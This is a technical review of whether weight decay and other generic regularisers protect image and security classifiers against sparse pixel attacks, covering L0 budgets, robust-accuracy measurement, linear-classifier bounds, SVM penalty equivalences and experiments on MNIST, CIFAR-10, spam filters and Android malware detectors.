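# Does generic regularisation protect image classifiers against sparse pixel attacks?

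## Sparse pixel attacks, regularisation and the measures used

A sparse pixel attack changes a few pixels of an image, each by any amount, until a classifier mislabels it. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) claimed in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, gives a classifier some protection against such attacks even without training on them.

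The claim matters because a defender may not know which attack to train against. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the classifier on attacked versions of the training images, so someone has to choose the attack beforehand. Galloway and colleagues argued that this improves robustness to the chosen kind of change but tends to worsen other weaknesses. Weight decay requires no such choice and adds only one term to the training objective, so it would be a simple defence if it weakened attacks that nobody had planned for.

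Sparse changes also have physical counterparts. Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* describes the attack as a test of how a model copes with failed pixels or a large local change, such as dirt on a windscreen. Stickers on road signs are the usual deliberate example, though Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) doubt in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers have much to gain from them.

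### What the attacker may change

Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 colour values, or features. On a scale from 0 to 1, let $x_{ij}$ be the value of channel $j$ at pixel $i$. Croce and Hein measure the distance from the original image $x$ to a changed image $z$ as

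$$\|z-x\|_0=\sum_{i=1}^{1024}\ \max_{j=1,2,3}\ \mathbb{1}[z_{ij}\neq x_{ij}],$$

which is the number of pixels where at least one channel differs. An attacker with a pixel budget of $k$ may submit any image in the set

$$C_k(x)=\{\,z\in[0,1]^{1024\times 3}:\ \|z-x\|_0\le k\,\}.$$

The L0 constraint limits how many pixels an attack can change, but not how much each one changes, as long as the result is still a valid colour.

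Most research on attacks uses dense constraints, which let every pixel change slightly. The L-infinity constraint caps the change to each colour value, typically at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The L2 constraint caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, often at 0.5.

An L-infinity attacker who shifts all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, spread so thinly that a person hardly sees it. Turning one black pixel white produces a change of almost the same length, 1.73, but the L0 count is 1 instead of 1,024. A sparse attacker who turns twenty black pixels white produces a change of length about 7.7, fifteen times the L2 cap, and moves individual values 32 times as far as the L-infinity cap permits. Neither kind of attacker can do everything the other can, so protection against one does not imply protection against the other.

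The L0 set is also hard to search. It is not convex, since averaging two 20-pixel changes in different places gives a 40-pixel change, which is over budget. The usual gradient methods for dense attacks therefore cannot be applied directly. Croce and Hein begin their attack by changing one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours, which takes only 8,192 evaluations for a 1,024-pixel image. But there are roughly 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of those pixels, not counting the choice of colours.

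A pixel budget can apply to each image or only to the average over a dataset. According to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), earlier attacks that use a trained generator report the average share of changed pixels, which lets them change more pixels in difficult images. The set $C_k(x)$ applies the limit $k$ to each image separately. Other attacks look for the smallest successful change to each image. Counting the images for which that change has size $k$ or less converts their results to a fixed budget.

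An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the model. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows the defence completely.

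### Pixels and colour values

Researchers count sparse changes in two ways, so the same number can describe different attacks. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel once if any of its channels changes. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) counts each colour value separately, out of 3,072. Galloway and colleagues also change each channel separately and give their budgets as percentages, sometimes labelled "pixels". *AutoAdversary* (2022) makes the same mistake by reporting an average of 320.1 changed values on CIFAR-10 as 10.42% of pixels. The figure is correct as a percentage of the 3,072 colour values, but 320 whole pixels would be 31% of the image.

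The table below gives the conversions for a CIFAR-10 image. The third column contains a range because an attacker can change three colour values in one pixel or one colour value in each of three pixels.

| Budget as stated | Colour values | Pixels affected | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 features | 24 | 8 to 24 | 0.8% to 2.3% |
| 1% of features | about 31 | 11 to 31 | 1.1% to 3.0% |
| 5% of features | about 154 | 52 to 154 | 5% to 15% |
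| 26% of features | about 800 | 267 to 800 | 26% to 78% |
| 20 pixels | up to 60 | 20 | 2.0% |

So budgets of 1% of features and 20 pixels are of the same order, but a budget of 26% of features is much larger. If those 800 values fall at random over the image, they touch about 60% of its pixels, so the change is hardly sparse.

In a colour image, changing $k$ features (single colour values) alters at most $k$ pixels, and changing $k$ pixels alters at most $3k$ features. A classifier's true robustness at 20 pixels therefore lies between its true robustness at 60 features and at 20 features. In grey-scale images the two units are the same, since each pixel has one value. A given budget is also a smaller share of a larger image, and 50 pixels is 0.1% of a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph.

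### Regularisers and adversarial training

A regulariser is a change to training meant to make a model generalise better to new images or respond more smoothly to its input, as opposed to fitting the training images more closely. Weight decay is the classic case. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss on one image (high when the model gives the correct label a low probability) and $N$ training images, the objective is

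$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the penalty multiplies every weight by $1-2\eta\lambda$ at each step, which is why it is called weight decay. Galloway and colleagues write the norm without the square in their analysis and also try an L1 version, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.

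Small weights do not protect a classifier by themselves. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier, including its offset, leaves every predicted label unchanged. The penalty can help only if it leads training to a different boundary between the classes.

A regulariser is generic, in the sense that matters here, if no attack takes part in the training. Besides weight decay there are three families to consider:

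- Output smoothing trains the network towards less confident predictions, for instance with softened labels or, in defensive distillation, with another network's output probabilities.
- Gradient penalties add a term for the size of the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
- Pixel removal trains the classifier on images that keep only a small random selection of their pixels.

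The line between generic regularisation and defences designed for attacks is not entirely clear. Galloway and colleagues group weight decay with adversarial training because both alter how the loss distributes penalties over the training images. That is fair mathematically, but it gives one name to the two methods they are comparing. Pixel removal is harder to classify. It removes pixels at random, so no attack is involved, but anyone who uses it has plainly thought about sparse changes beforehand. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of protection against unforeseen attacks than success with weight decay would be.

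Adversarial training has a different objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form of a min-max problem, which for a finite training set reads

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{z\in C(x_i)} L(\theta,z,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches all permitted versions of an image for the one with the highest loss. The outer minimum is training on what the attack found. Mądry and colleagues studied dense adversarial training, where $C$ is the L-infinity set. Zhong and Liu train networks with $C_k$ instead, which is sparse adversarial training. In practice the inner maximum cannot be computed exactly, so training uses the best change that a short attack can find.

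The defender has to specify the set $C$ before training starts because it appears in the formula. If the loss is low for every image in $C(x_i)$, no permitted attack on $x_i$ succeeds, but this does not rule out successful attacks outside the set. Weight decay is appealing because its objective requires no such set, but this is also the reason to doubt its protection, since nothing in the objective refers to the changes a sparse attacker makes.

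### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the limits of an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. To define robust accuracy, take the margin $m_i(z)$, the model's score for the correct class of image $i$ minus its best score for any other class. An attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative. Robust accuracy at pixel budget $k$, over $N$ test images, is

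$$R_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\big[\,m_i(z)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } z\in C_k(x_i)\,\big].$$

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because $C_k(x_i)$ includes the unaltered image, and it cannot rise as $k$ grows. Its denominator is the whole test set, including images the model misclassified before the attack, so it is not directly comparable with an attack success rate calculated only over correctly classified images. For example, if a model has 80% clean accuracy and an attack breaks half of the images it had classified correctly, the success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 40%.

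Nobody can check every image in $C_k(x_i)$, so researchers use an attack to search it and count the images that are still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust, since a better search might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks bring it closer to the true value. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain this for dense attacks in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, and the same reasoning applies to sparse ones.

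Measured robust accuracy can vary greatly with the attack used. Zhong and Liu tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained against sparse attacks using earlier researchers' methods and had a clean accuracy of 77.5%. At the same nominal budget of 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 62.8% under SparseFool but 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks. Judged by the SparseFool result alone, the network would have seemed well defended. Dense attacks have also lowered published estimates of robust accuracy, but by less. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports 53.42% for one defence with a published figure of 58%.

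An ensemble of attacks helps most when it counts an image as broken if any member breaks it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for this over the older practice of reporting only the single most successful attack. If two attacks each break a different half of the test set, the older method gives 50% robust accuracy and the image-by-image count gives zero. The image-by-image result is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because attacks outside the ensemble may break more images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a new sparse attack and tests it in 13 CIFAR-10 configurations. Across these, the new attack broke 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack broke 263 that the new attack missed.

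Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no change to up to a stated number of pixels alters a prediction. True robust accuracy lies between the share of images that are correctly classified and certified, and the share that are still correctly classified under attack. Without a certificate, high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

### Three tests for each result

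Carlini and colleagues wrote a long checklist for evaluating defences and warned against following it mindlessly. Three of its items matter most for claims about regularisers.

Carlini and colleagues recommend removing parts of a defence and attacking a similar model that lacks them. For weight decay, this means comparing networks that differ only in $\lambda$, with the same architecture, data and length of training. The best-known CIFAR-10 comparison in the 2018 paper instead compares a small network with weight decay to a far larger, adversarially trained one, so a difference between them could come from size or adversarial training as easily as from weight decay.

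Off-the-shelf attacks at default settings are a weak test of robustness because their designers tuned them on other models, so the attack needs adapting to each network. Gradient masking can also make robust accuracy look high. The network's gradients become uninformative and gradient-based attacks stall, although the damaging images still exist. Masking is usually suspected when a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, but this is weaker evidence for sparse attacks. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, random search beat the gradient-based attacks on seven of twelve CIFAR-10 networks, including an ordinarily trained one. A single pixel can change so much that the gradient at the starting point predicts the effect badly, even without masking. A sound sparse evaluation therefore needs both kinds of attack, run afresh against every network.

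A gain in robust accuracy under weight decay means little unless one knows how much clean accuracy was lost. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that labels every image "frog" has a clean accuracy of 10%. Its robust accuracy is also 10% against every attack at every budget, which is higher than the 2.4% of the network that Zhong and Liu tested. A strong enough weight penalty pushes a network towards this kind of constant output.

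## Linear classifiers attacked in a few features

Sorting a list is enough to find the worst sparse attack on a linear classifier. We can therefore compute the classifier's robust accuracy exactly instead of only finding an upper bound, and a short calculation shows which weight penalties should help.

### What k changes can do to a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each of its $d$ features by a weight and adds an offset $b$:

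$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i x_i+b .$$

A linear classifier predicts one class when the score $f(x)$ is positive and the other when it is negative. If an input belongs to the positive class and has a positive score, that score is its margin $m$, and an attack succeeds once the score falls below zero.

Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $z_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i-z_i)$. This is at most $|w_i|$, because no feature can move by more than 1. The effects of different changes simply add up, so the best an attacker can hope for is to hit the features with the largest absolute weights. Writing $|w_{(1)}|\ge|w_{(2)}|\ge\dots$ for the absolute weights in descending order, $k$ changes achieve at most

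$$f(x)-f(z)\ \le\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}|w_{(j)}| .$$

An attacker reaches this limit only if the $k$ features with the largest absolute weights all sit at the end of their range that supports the correct class. A feature with a positive weight that is already at 0, for example, cannot be lowered to reduce the score. The exact worst case is the sum of the $k$ largest losses in score that individual features allow, where feature $i$ allows a loss of $w_ix_i$ if its weight is positive and $|w_i|(1-x_i)$ if it is negative. If the budget counts pixels in a colour image, each pixel's loss is the sum of the losses from its three colour values, and the worst case is the sum of the $k$ largest pixel losses.

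Two lower bounds on the number of changes follow. None of the $k$ largest weights exceeds the largest one, $\|w\|_\infty$, so their sum is at most $k\|w\|_\infty$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a different limit, $\sqrt{k}\,\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the L2 norm that weight decay penalises. A successful attack has to lower the score by more than $m$, so it needs

$$k>\frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k>\left(\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

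In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) derive an equivalent form of the largest-weight bound. They show that the score lost per changed feature is at most the average of the $k$ largest weights, and therefore at most the largest weight.

The ratio $m/\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean distance from the input to the boundary between the classes, which connects the L2 bound to dense attacks. Ruling out every attack on 20 features with this bound requires a distance of $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. For a linear classifier that just withstands the usual L2 attack of length 0.5, the bound guarantees only that $k>0.25$, which is true of any attack because it must change at least one feature.

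### The same score from three sets of weights

An example with 100 binary features shows how much the distribution of the weights matters. Let the score be $\sum_i w_i(x_i-\tfrac12)$, and let the input be all ones. Each feature then adds half its weight to the score, and switching a feature to 0 lowers the score by its full weight. Each of the three classifiers in the table has weights that sum to 1, so each gives this input a score of 0.5.

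| Weights | Largest weight | L2 norm | Changes needed | Bound from largest weight | Bound from L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 51 | more than 50 | more than 25 |
| 10 of 0.05, 90 of 0.5/90 | 0.05 | 0.167 | 11 | more than 10 | more than 9 |
| 5 of 0.2, 95 of 0 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 3 | more than 2.5 | more than 1.25 |

With equal weights, 50 changes bring the score to zero and the 51st flips the label. In the middle row, changing the ten heavy features cancels the whole 0.5, and one more change of any size flips the label. With only five features in use, the attacker needs to change three of them. The bound from the largest weight gives the correct number of changes in each case. The L2 bound is valid but looser, guaranteeing only that an attacker needs at least 26, 10 and 2 changes for the three rows.

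A dense attack that moves every feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon$ for all three classifiers. Their resistance to sparse attacks, however, differs by a factor of 17.

Both bounds can also be much too pessimistic. If one feature has a weight of 0.2 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.8 equally, the bound from the largest weight is again 2.5 and the L2 bound is about 5.4. An attacker actually needs 39 changes, because only one of them can use the heavy feature. The number of changes needed depends on the sum of the $k$ largest weights, so one large weight does little harm if the rest of the score is spread over many features.

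### Which penalties should help

Multiplying all the weights and the offset by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so an attacker still needs the same number of changes. If the equal weights were 1 instead of 0.01, the score would be 50 and the attacker would still need 51 changes.

Penalties matter because the training loss depends on the scale of the weights. Larger scores on the correct side reduce the loss, but larger weights increase the penalty, so training settles on weights that produce large scores on the correct side with a small penalty. The norm used in the penalty determines which weights these are.

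Suppose that the average values of feature $i$ in the two classes differ by $a_i$, and that training has to separate the average scores by 1, so $\sum_i a_iw_i=1$. Let $a_i$ be 1 for 95 features and 1.1 for the other five, which are slightly more informative. The cheapest solution then looks quite different under each penalty:

- An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, puts everything on the five better features. It is indifferent to how they share the weight, so a single feature may carry all of it.
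- An L2 penalty makes each weight proportional to $a_i$. The five better features get weights 10% larger than the rest.
- An L-infinity penalty, on the largest absolute weight, makes all 100 weights equal.

L-infinity regularisation should thus help most directly against sparse attacks, and L1 should make them easier. L2 lies in between, because it spreads the score over many features if they are about equally informative, but still gives a feature ten times as informative as the others ten times the weight. How much weight decay helps a linear classifier therefore depends on the data, which matters for the 2018 paper's experiment on handwritten 3s and 7s. For neural networks, the input gradient replaces the weights in these formulas, but only for small changes to the input.

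Dense attacks reverse the ranking, because the damage from an L-infinity attack is proportional to the L1 norm of the weights. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, so defend a linear classifier against L-infinity attacks by making its input representation sparse. Steunou (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, proves that for linear classifiers on compressed images, the guaranteed radius against L-infinity and L2 attacks grows as the matching norm of the combined weights shrinks. Sparser projections also did better in his experiments. Neither result is evidence that sparse weights help against changes to a few pixels.

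### Regularisation as robustness to a hidden attack

The link between penalties and attacks is exact for one important type of linear classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) minimises a weight penalty plus the hinge loss, $\max[0,\,1-y f(x)]$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for $N$ training examples that no linear classifier separates perfectly, the problem

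$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^*\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big[0,\,1-y_i(w^\top(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big]$$

is equivalent to

$$\min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\|+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big[0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big].$$

The upper problem resembles adversarial training, with an inner maximum over disturbances $\delta_i$ of the training examples. The lower one is ordinary training with a weight penalty. The asterisk marks the dual norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. An L-infinity penalty therefore corresponds to disturbances whose total change, measured by the L1 norm, is limited but can be concentrated in a few features. An L1 penalty corresponds to dense L-infinity disturbances.

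The proof uses the fact that a disturbance of size $s$ shifts an example's score by at most $s\|w\|$, and so raises its hinge loss by at most that much. The disturbances have total size $c$, so the total loss rises by at most $c\|w\|$. The attacker achieves this maximum by applying the whole disturbance to one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because any further drop in that example's score raises its hinge loss by the same amount. If the data are not separable, such an example exists for every choice of weights.

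Xu and colleagues also prove a more general version that allows any bounded, symmetric set of disturbances, which covers the sparse case. If an attacker can change at most $k$ features, each by at most 1, the matching penalty is the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights, the same expression that bounds the damage from a sparse attack. This sum is the L-infinity norm for $k=1$ and the L1 norm for $k=d$. The L-infinity penalty is therefore exact for an attacker who can change one feature, but only an approximation for larger budgets.

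This equivalence is limited because the budget $c$ covers the whole training set, whereas a real attacker gets a fresh budget for every image. For an SVM that minimises $\|w\|_\infty$ plus $C$ times the hinge losses, the budget is $c=1/C$. With $C=1$, that is enough to change one feature completely in one training example. Giving every example its own budget of $c$ could make the penalty $N$ times as large, and Xu and colleagues consider such penalties overly conservative.

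The theorem also concerns the loss on disturbed training examples, not accuracy on attacked test images. If the training data are separable, the attacker wastes part of the budget lowering a safe example's score to 1, so the penalty is only an upper bound on the damage. The same paper extends the result to kernel SVMs, which are linear in a transformed feature space, but the disturbances are then in that space too. The paper does not cover deep networks with weight decay. The theorem does establish which kind of disturbance each penalty works against, and an experiment can check this.

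### Spam filters and malware detectors

Attacks on a few features arise naturally in computer security. A spammer, for example, can change a few words but not the whole message. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compared SVMs with five penalties: L2, L1, L-infinity, the elastic net (a mixture of L1 and L2), and the paper's own mixture of L1 and L-infinity, called octagonal.

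Their spam filter used 200 binary features, each recording whether an email contains a certain word. The emails came from a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam messages. They also tested a detector for malicious PDF files, with 114 features that count keywords. The attacker could add keywords to a PDF but not remove any, since removal might break the malicious code. For each task they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The attacker knew the classifier completely.

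As the theory predicts, the L-infinity SVM was the most secure of the five in both tasks. Its detection performance fell most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal SVM was somewhat less secure but had many zero weights, which make a classifier faster. On the PDF files it was still more secure than the standard L2 SVM.

However, the researchers did not tune these classifiers for clean performance alone. They chose each penalty's strength to maximise a sum of clean performance, the share of zero weights, and the evenness of the weights,

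$$E=\frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}.$$

This measure is 1 for equal weights and $1/d$ when only one weight is non-zero. For the three classifiers in the 100-feature example it is 1, 0.2 and 0.05. There was therefore some pressure on all the SVMs, including the standard one, to spread their weights, but the L-infinity version still did best.

The same paper compares sparse and dense attacks on an image of a handwritten 9, which the attacker tries to turn into an 8. The L-infinity and octagonal SVMs held up better against the sparse attack, while the standard and elastic-net SVMs did better against the dense one. This is only one image, and the sparse attack was limited by the total change rather than the number of pixels. If grey values run from 0 to 255, the limit of 2,000 is equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white.

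The Android study by Demontis and colleagues is much larger and gives detection rates. It concerns Drebin, a malware detector that runs a linear SVM on features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The dataset had 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. The researchers kept the 10,000 binary features, out of more than a million, that best distinguished benign from malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 for attackers who have to build their own copy of the detector, and tested on the rest.

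The comparison covered three main classifiers. The first was Drebin's standard SVM, which already has an L2 penalty. The second averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the examples and half of the features, which tends to even out the weights. The third, Sec-SVM, kept the L2 penalty and added fixed upper and lower limits on every weight, which has much the same effect as an L-infinity penalty.

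The strongest attacker knew the weights and went through the features in order of absolute weight, switching each one if that lowered the malware score. It was not allowed to make some switches, such as removing a permission the app needs. With binary features and a linear score, no other attack under the same rules does better, so the results are true worst cases for this attacker.

| Classifier | Largest absolute weight | Changes that cut detection to 60% | Detection without attack |
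|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | about 2.5 | 2 | below the average of 50 SVMs |
| Average of 50 SVMs | about 1 | not stated | highest, above 96% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 15 | slightly below the standard SVM |

The detection rates are for a 1% false alarm rate on benign apps. Demontis and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, though going from 2 to 15 is a factor of 7.5. The difference in weights explains most of the improvement. In the standard SVM, one change could lower the score by 2.5, which is more than the score of 1 at which the hinge loss reaches zero. In Sec-SVM, lowering the score that much took at least five changes. Sec-SVM's weights were also more even relative to their total. Among the features that the attack changed most often, the one with the largest weight had 0.25% of the total absolute weight in the standard SVM and 0.04% in Sec-SVM, compared with 0.01%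 per feature under an equal split.

This is good evidence that limiting the largest weights makes sparse attacks harder, with little loss of performance on clean data. It is weaker evidence for generic regularisation, because the researchers chose Sec-SVM's limits by simulating the attack on validation data. It also provides very little evidence about weight decay. The standard SVM that failed after two changes had an L2 penalty, and the researchers used the same penalty strength for all the classifiers, so the experiment measures the effect of adding weight limits to weight decay, without comparing weight decay to no penalty.

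Fifteen changes are also only 0.15% of the 10,000 features. With many more changes, an attacker can make malware almost identical to benign apps in the features Drebin uses, and then no choice of weights can separate them.

### When features have no limits

All the results so far assume that features stay between 0 and 1. Without that limit, changing one feature is enough to defeat any linear classifier that has at least one non-zero weight, even if its weights are all equal. The classifier with 100 equal weights withstood 50 changes within that limit, but setting one feature to −100 lowers its score from 0.5 to about −0.5.

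Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study this problem for data in which each class has Gaussian noise around its own centre. Without an attacker, the best classifier for such data is linear. The paper defines error under an attacker who sees the input and its label before choosing what to change. If that attacker can change one feature by any amount, they can make any linear classifier that uses its input wrong every time. The paper gives the error of any linear classifier in this case as 1/2, the same as guessing, but by its own definition only a classifier that ignores its input has that error.

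Their remedy is truncation. The classifier computes the products $w_ix_i$, sorts them in descending order as $s_1\ge\dots\ge s_d$, and discards the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest before adding up the rest:

$$\langle w,x\rangle_k=\sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k}s_i .$$

An attacker who changes $k$ features can create at most $k$ extreme values, and truncation removes them. Delgosha and colleagues prove that the truncated score of the attacked input differs from the ordinary score of the original by at most $8k$ times the largest absolute product in the original. This bound does not depend on the attacker's values, however extreme they are.

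In the 100-feature example, where the products are $w_i(x_i-\tfrac12)$, equal weights make every product 0.005. Truncation with $k=10$ discards the ten largest and ten smallest products, leaving a score of 0.4. If an attacker gives ten features enormous negative values, their products become the ten smallest, so truncation discards them along with ten of the others, and the score stays at 0.4.

Weights still need to be spread out when truncation is used. With five weights of 0.2, truncation at $k=3$ discards three of the five useful products and leaves a score of 0.2, which two changes are enough to bring to zero. Truncation also does not always help when feature values are limited. With equal weights and binary features, the attacker needs 51 changes with or without truncation at $k=10$.

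Delgosha and colleagues also ask how many feature changes any classifier could withstand. If all $d$ features are equally informative, the limit is about $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. When the attacker can change far fewer features than this, the truncated classifier's error approaches 15.9%, the lowest possible error without an attack in their model. No classifier does better than guessing if the attacker can change far more than $\sqrt d$ features, because the attacker can then give the features the same distribution for both classes.

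These statements hold in the limit of very many features and are of little use for small images. With $d=3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, the proven upper bound on the truncated classifier's error is already 81% when one feature is changed. The proof that attacks are unstoppable applies only from about 445 changes, where it shows that every classifier's error is at least 38%. A later paper, *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022), extends the positive result to other kinds of noise, again in the limit of large $d$.

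In one of their examples, one feature is clearly more informative than the rest, with a mean of $d^{-1/3}$, while the others have means of about $d^{-1/2}$. A truncated classifier that uses all the features can neutralise budgets up to roughly $d^{1/3}$. Ignoring the most informative feature raises this limit to roughly $d^{1/2}$. An L2 penalty instead gives that feature the largest weight.

In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) built truncation into the first layer of neural networks and combined it with sparse adversarial training. They attacked the networks with Sparse-RS, a black-box attack based on random search, and let changed pixels go up to 100 times beyond the normal range. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a five-layer network without truncation had 98.0% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at three pixels,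 even after adversarial training. The truncated network had 98.7% clean accuracy, and with 5,000 attack queries per image its robust accuracy was 93.0% at three pixels and 58.8% at eight. With only 300 queries, its robust accuracy at eight pixels was 85.9%, so more than 5,000 queries would probably have lowered it below 58.8%.

Truncation is not a generic regulariser, because the defender has to choose $k$ in advance, and these networks were also trained on attacks. The experiments show that robustness can depend heavily on the range allowed for the features. In a separate test, Beliaev and colleagues measured the median number of pixels that the Pointwise Attack, which greedily undoes unnecessary changes, had to alter per image. For the plain MNIST network, the median was 1 with the extended range and 13 when pixels had to stay within the normal range. For a plain CIFAR-10 network, the limit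 raised the median only from 2 to 3.

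## Weight decay on handwritten 3s and 7s

Galloway and colleagues first compared weight decay with adversarial training on a logistic regression, a linear classifier, that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It computes a linear score and converts it into a probability. The images come from MNIST and have 28 × 28 = 784 grey-scale pixels, with values from 0 for background to 1 for ink.

They took the problem from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used it to show that even a linear classifier is easy to fool. The paper's logistic regression mislabelled 1.6% of the clean test digits, but 99% once an attacker could shift every pixel by 0.25.

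### Scaling the loss and shifting the data

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a 3 and $-1$ for a 7. Training minimises the average of $\zeta(y f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the linear score and $\zeta(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows almost linearly as the score moves further to the wrong side.

The score equals $\|w\|_2\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary, with a sign for the side it is on. With an L2 penalty, the objective is therefore

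$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \zeta\big(\|w\|_2\; y_i d(x_i)\big)+\lambda\|w\|_2 .$$

In the first term, the norm only scales the distances. Weight decay keeps the norm small, so the loss changes more gradually with distance.

Galloway and colleagues plot the loss for weight norms $\|w\|_2$ of 5, 0.5 and 0.05. An image's influence on the boundary depends on the slope of the loss at its position. If two training images are at distance 1 from the boundary, one on the right side and one on the wrong side, the misclassified image has $e^{\|w\|_2}$ times as much influence as the other. That factor is 148 for a norm of 5, 1.65 for 0.5 and 1.05 for 0.05. As weight decay increases, training shifts from responding mostly to mistakes and near-mistakes to weighting all images almost equally.

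Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, work out where the boundary then ends up. For a small norm, $\zeta$ is approximately $\log 2-\tfrac12\|w\|_2\,y\,d(x)$, so minimising the loss means maximising the average of $y\,d(x)$. If the classes are equally large and have mean images $\mu_3$ and $\mu_7$, this average is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i d(x_i)=\tfrac12\,\|\mu_3-\mu_7\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

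where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the line joining the two mean images. It is largest at $\theta=0$, when the weights are proportional to the average 3 minus the average 7. Apart from the offset, this is the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each image the label of the closer class mean. It spreads the score over all the pixels where 3s and 7s typically differ, in proportion to the difference.

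Without much decay, the boundary can tilt away from this position to accommodate a few awkward training images. It usually tilts along directions in which the digits vary little, so it passes close to nearly all of them. This idea comes from Tanay and Griffin (2016), *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. In the 2018 paper, they trained 81 SVMs with different penalty strengths for every pair of digits. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, and the average distance to the boundary was largest with a strong one. Test error was lowest in between, so increasing the distance beyond that point reduces accuracy on clean images.

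Adversarial training leaves the slope of the loss alone and moves the data. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ does most damage by moving each image straight towards the boundary, which gives the loss

$$\zeta\big(\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)\big).$$

If the attacker may instead shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts each one in the direction that increases the loss. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst case, and the loss becomes $\zeta\big(y f(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$.

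A moderate shift forces the classifier to keep a wider margin, but Galloway and colleagues expect training to become unstable if $\varepsilon$ is so large that all the shifted images lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. For L2 shifts with $\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12\|\mu_3-\mu_7\|_2$, the classifier can do no better than ignore the image. The average shifted score is then zero or negative whatever the weights. Because $\zeta$ is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score, which is at least $\log 2$. A classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of exactly $\log 2$.

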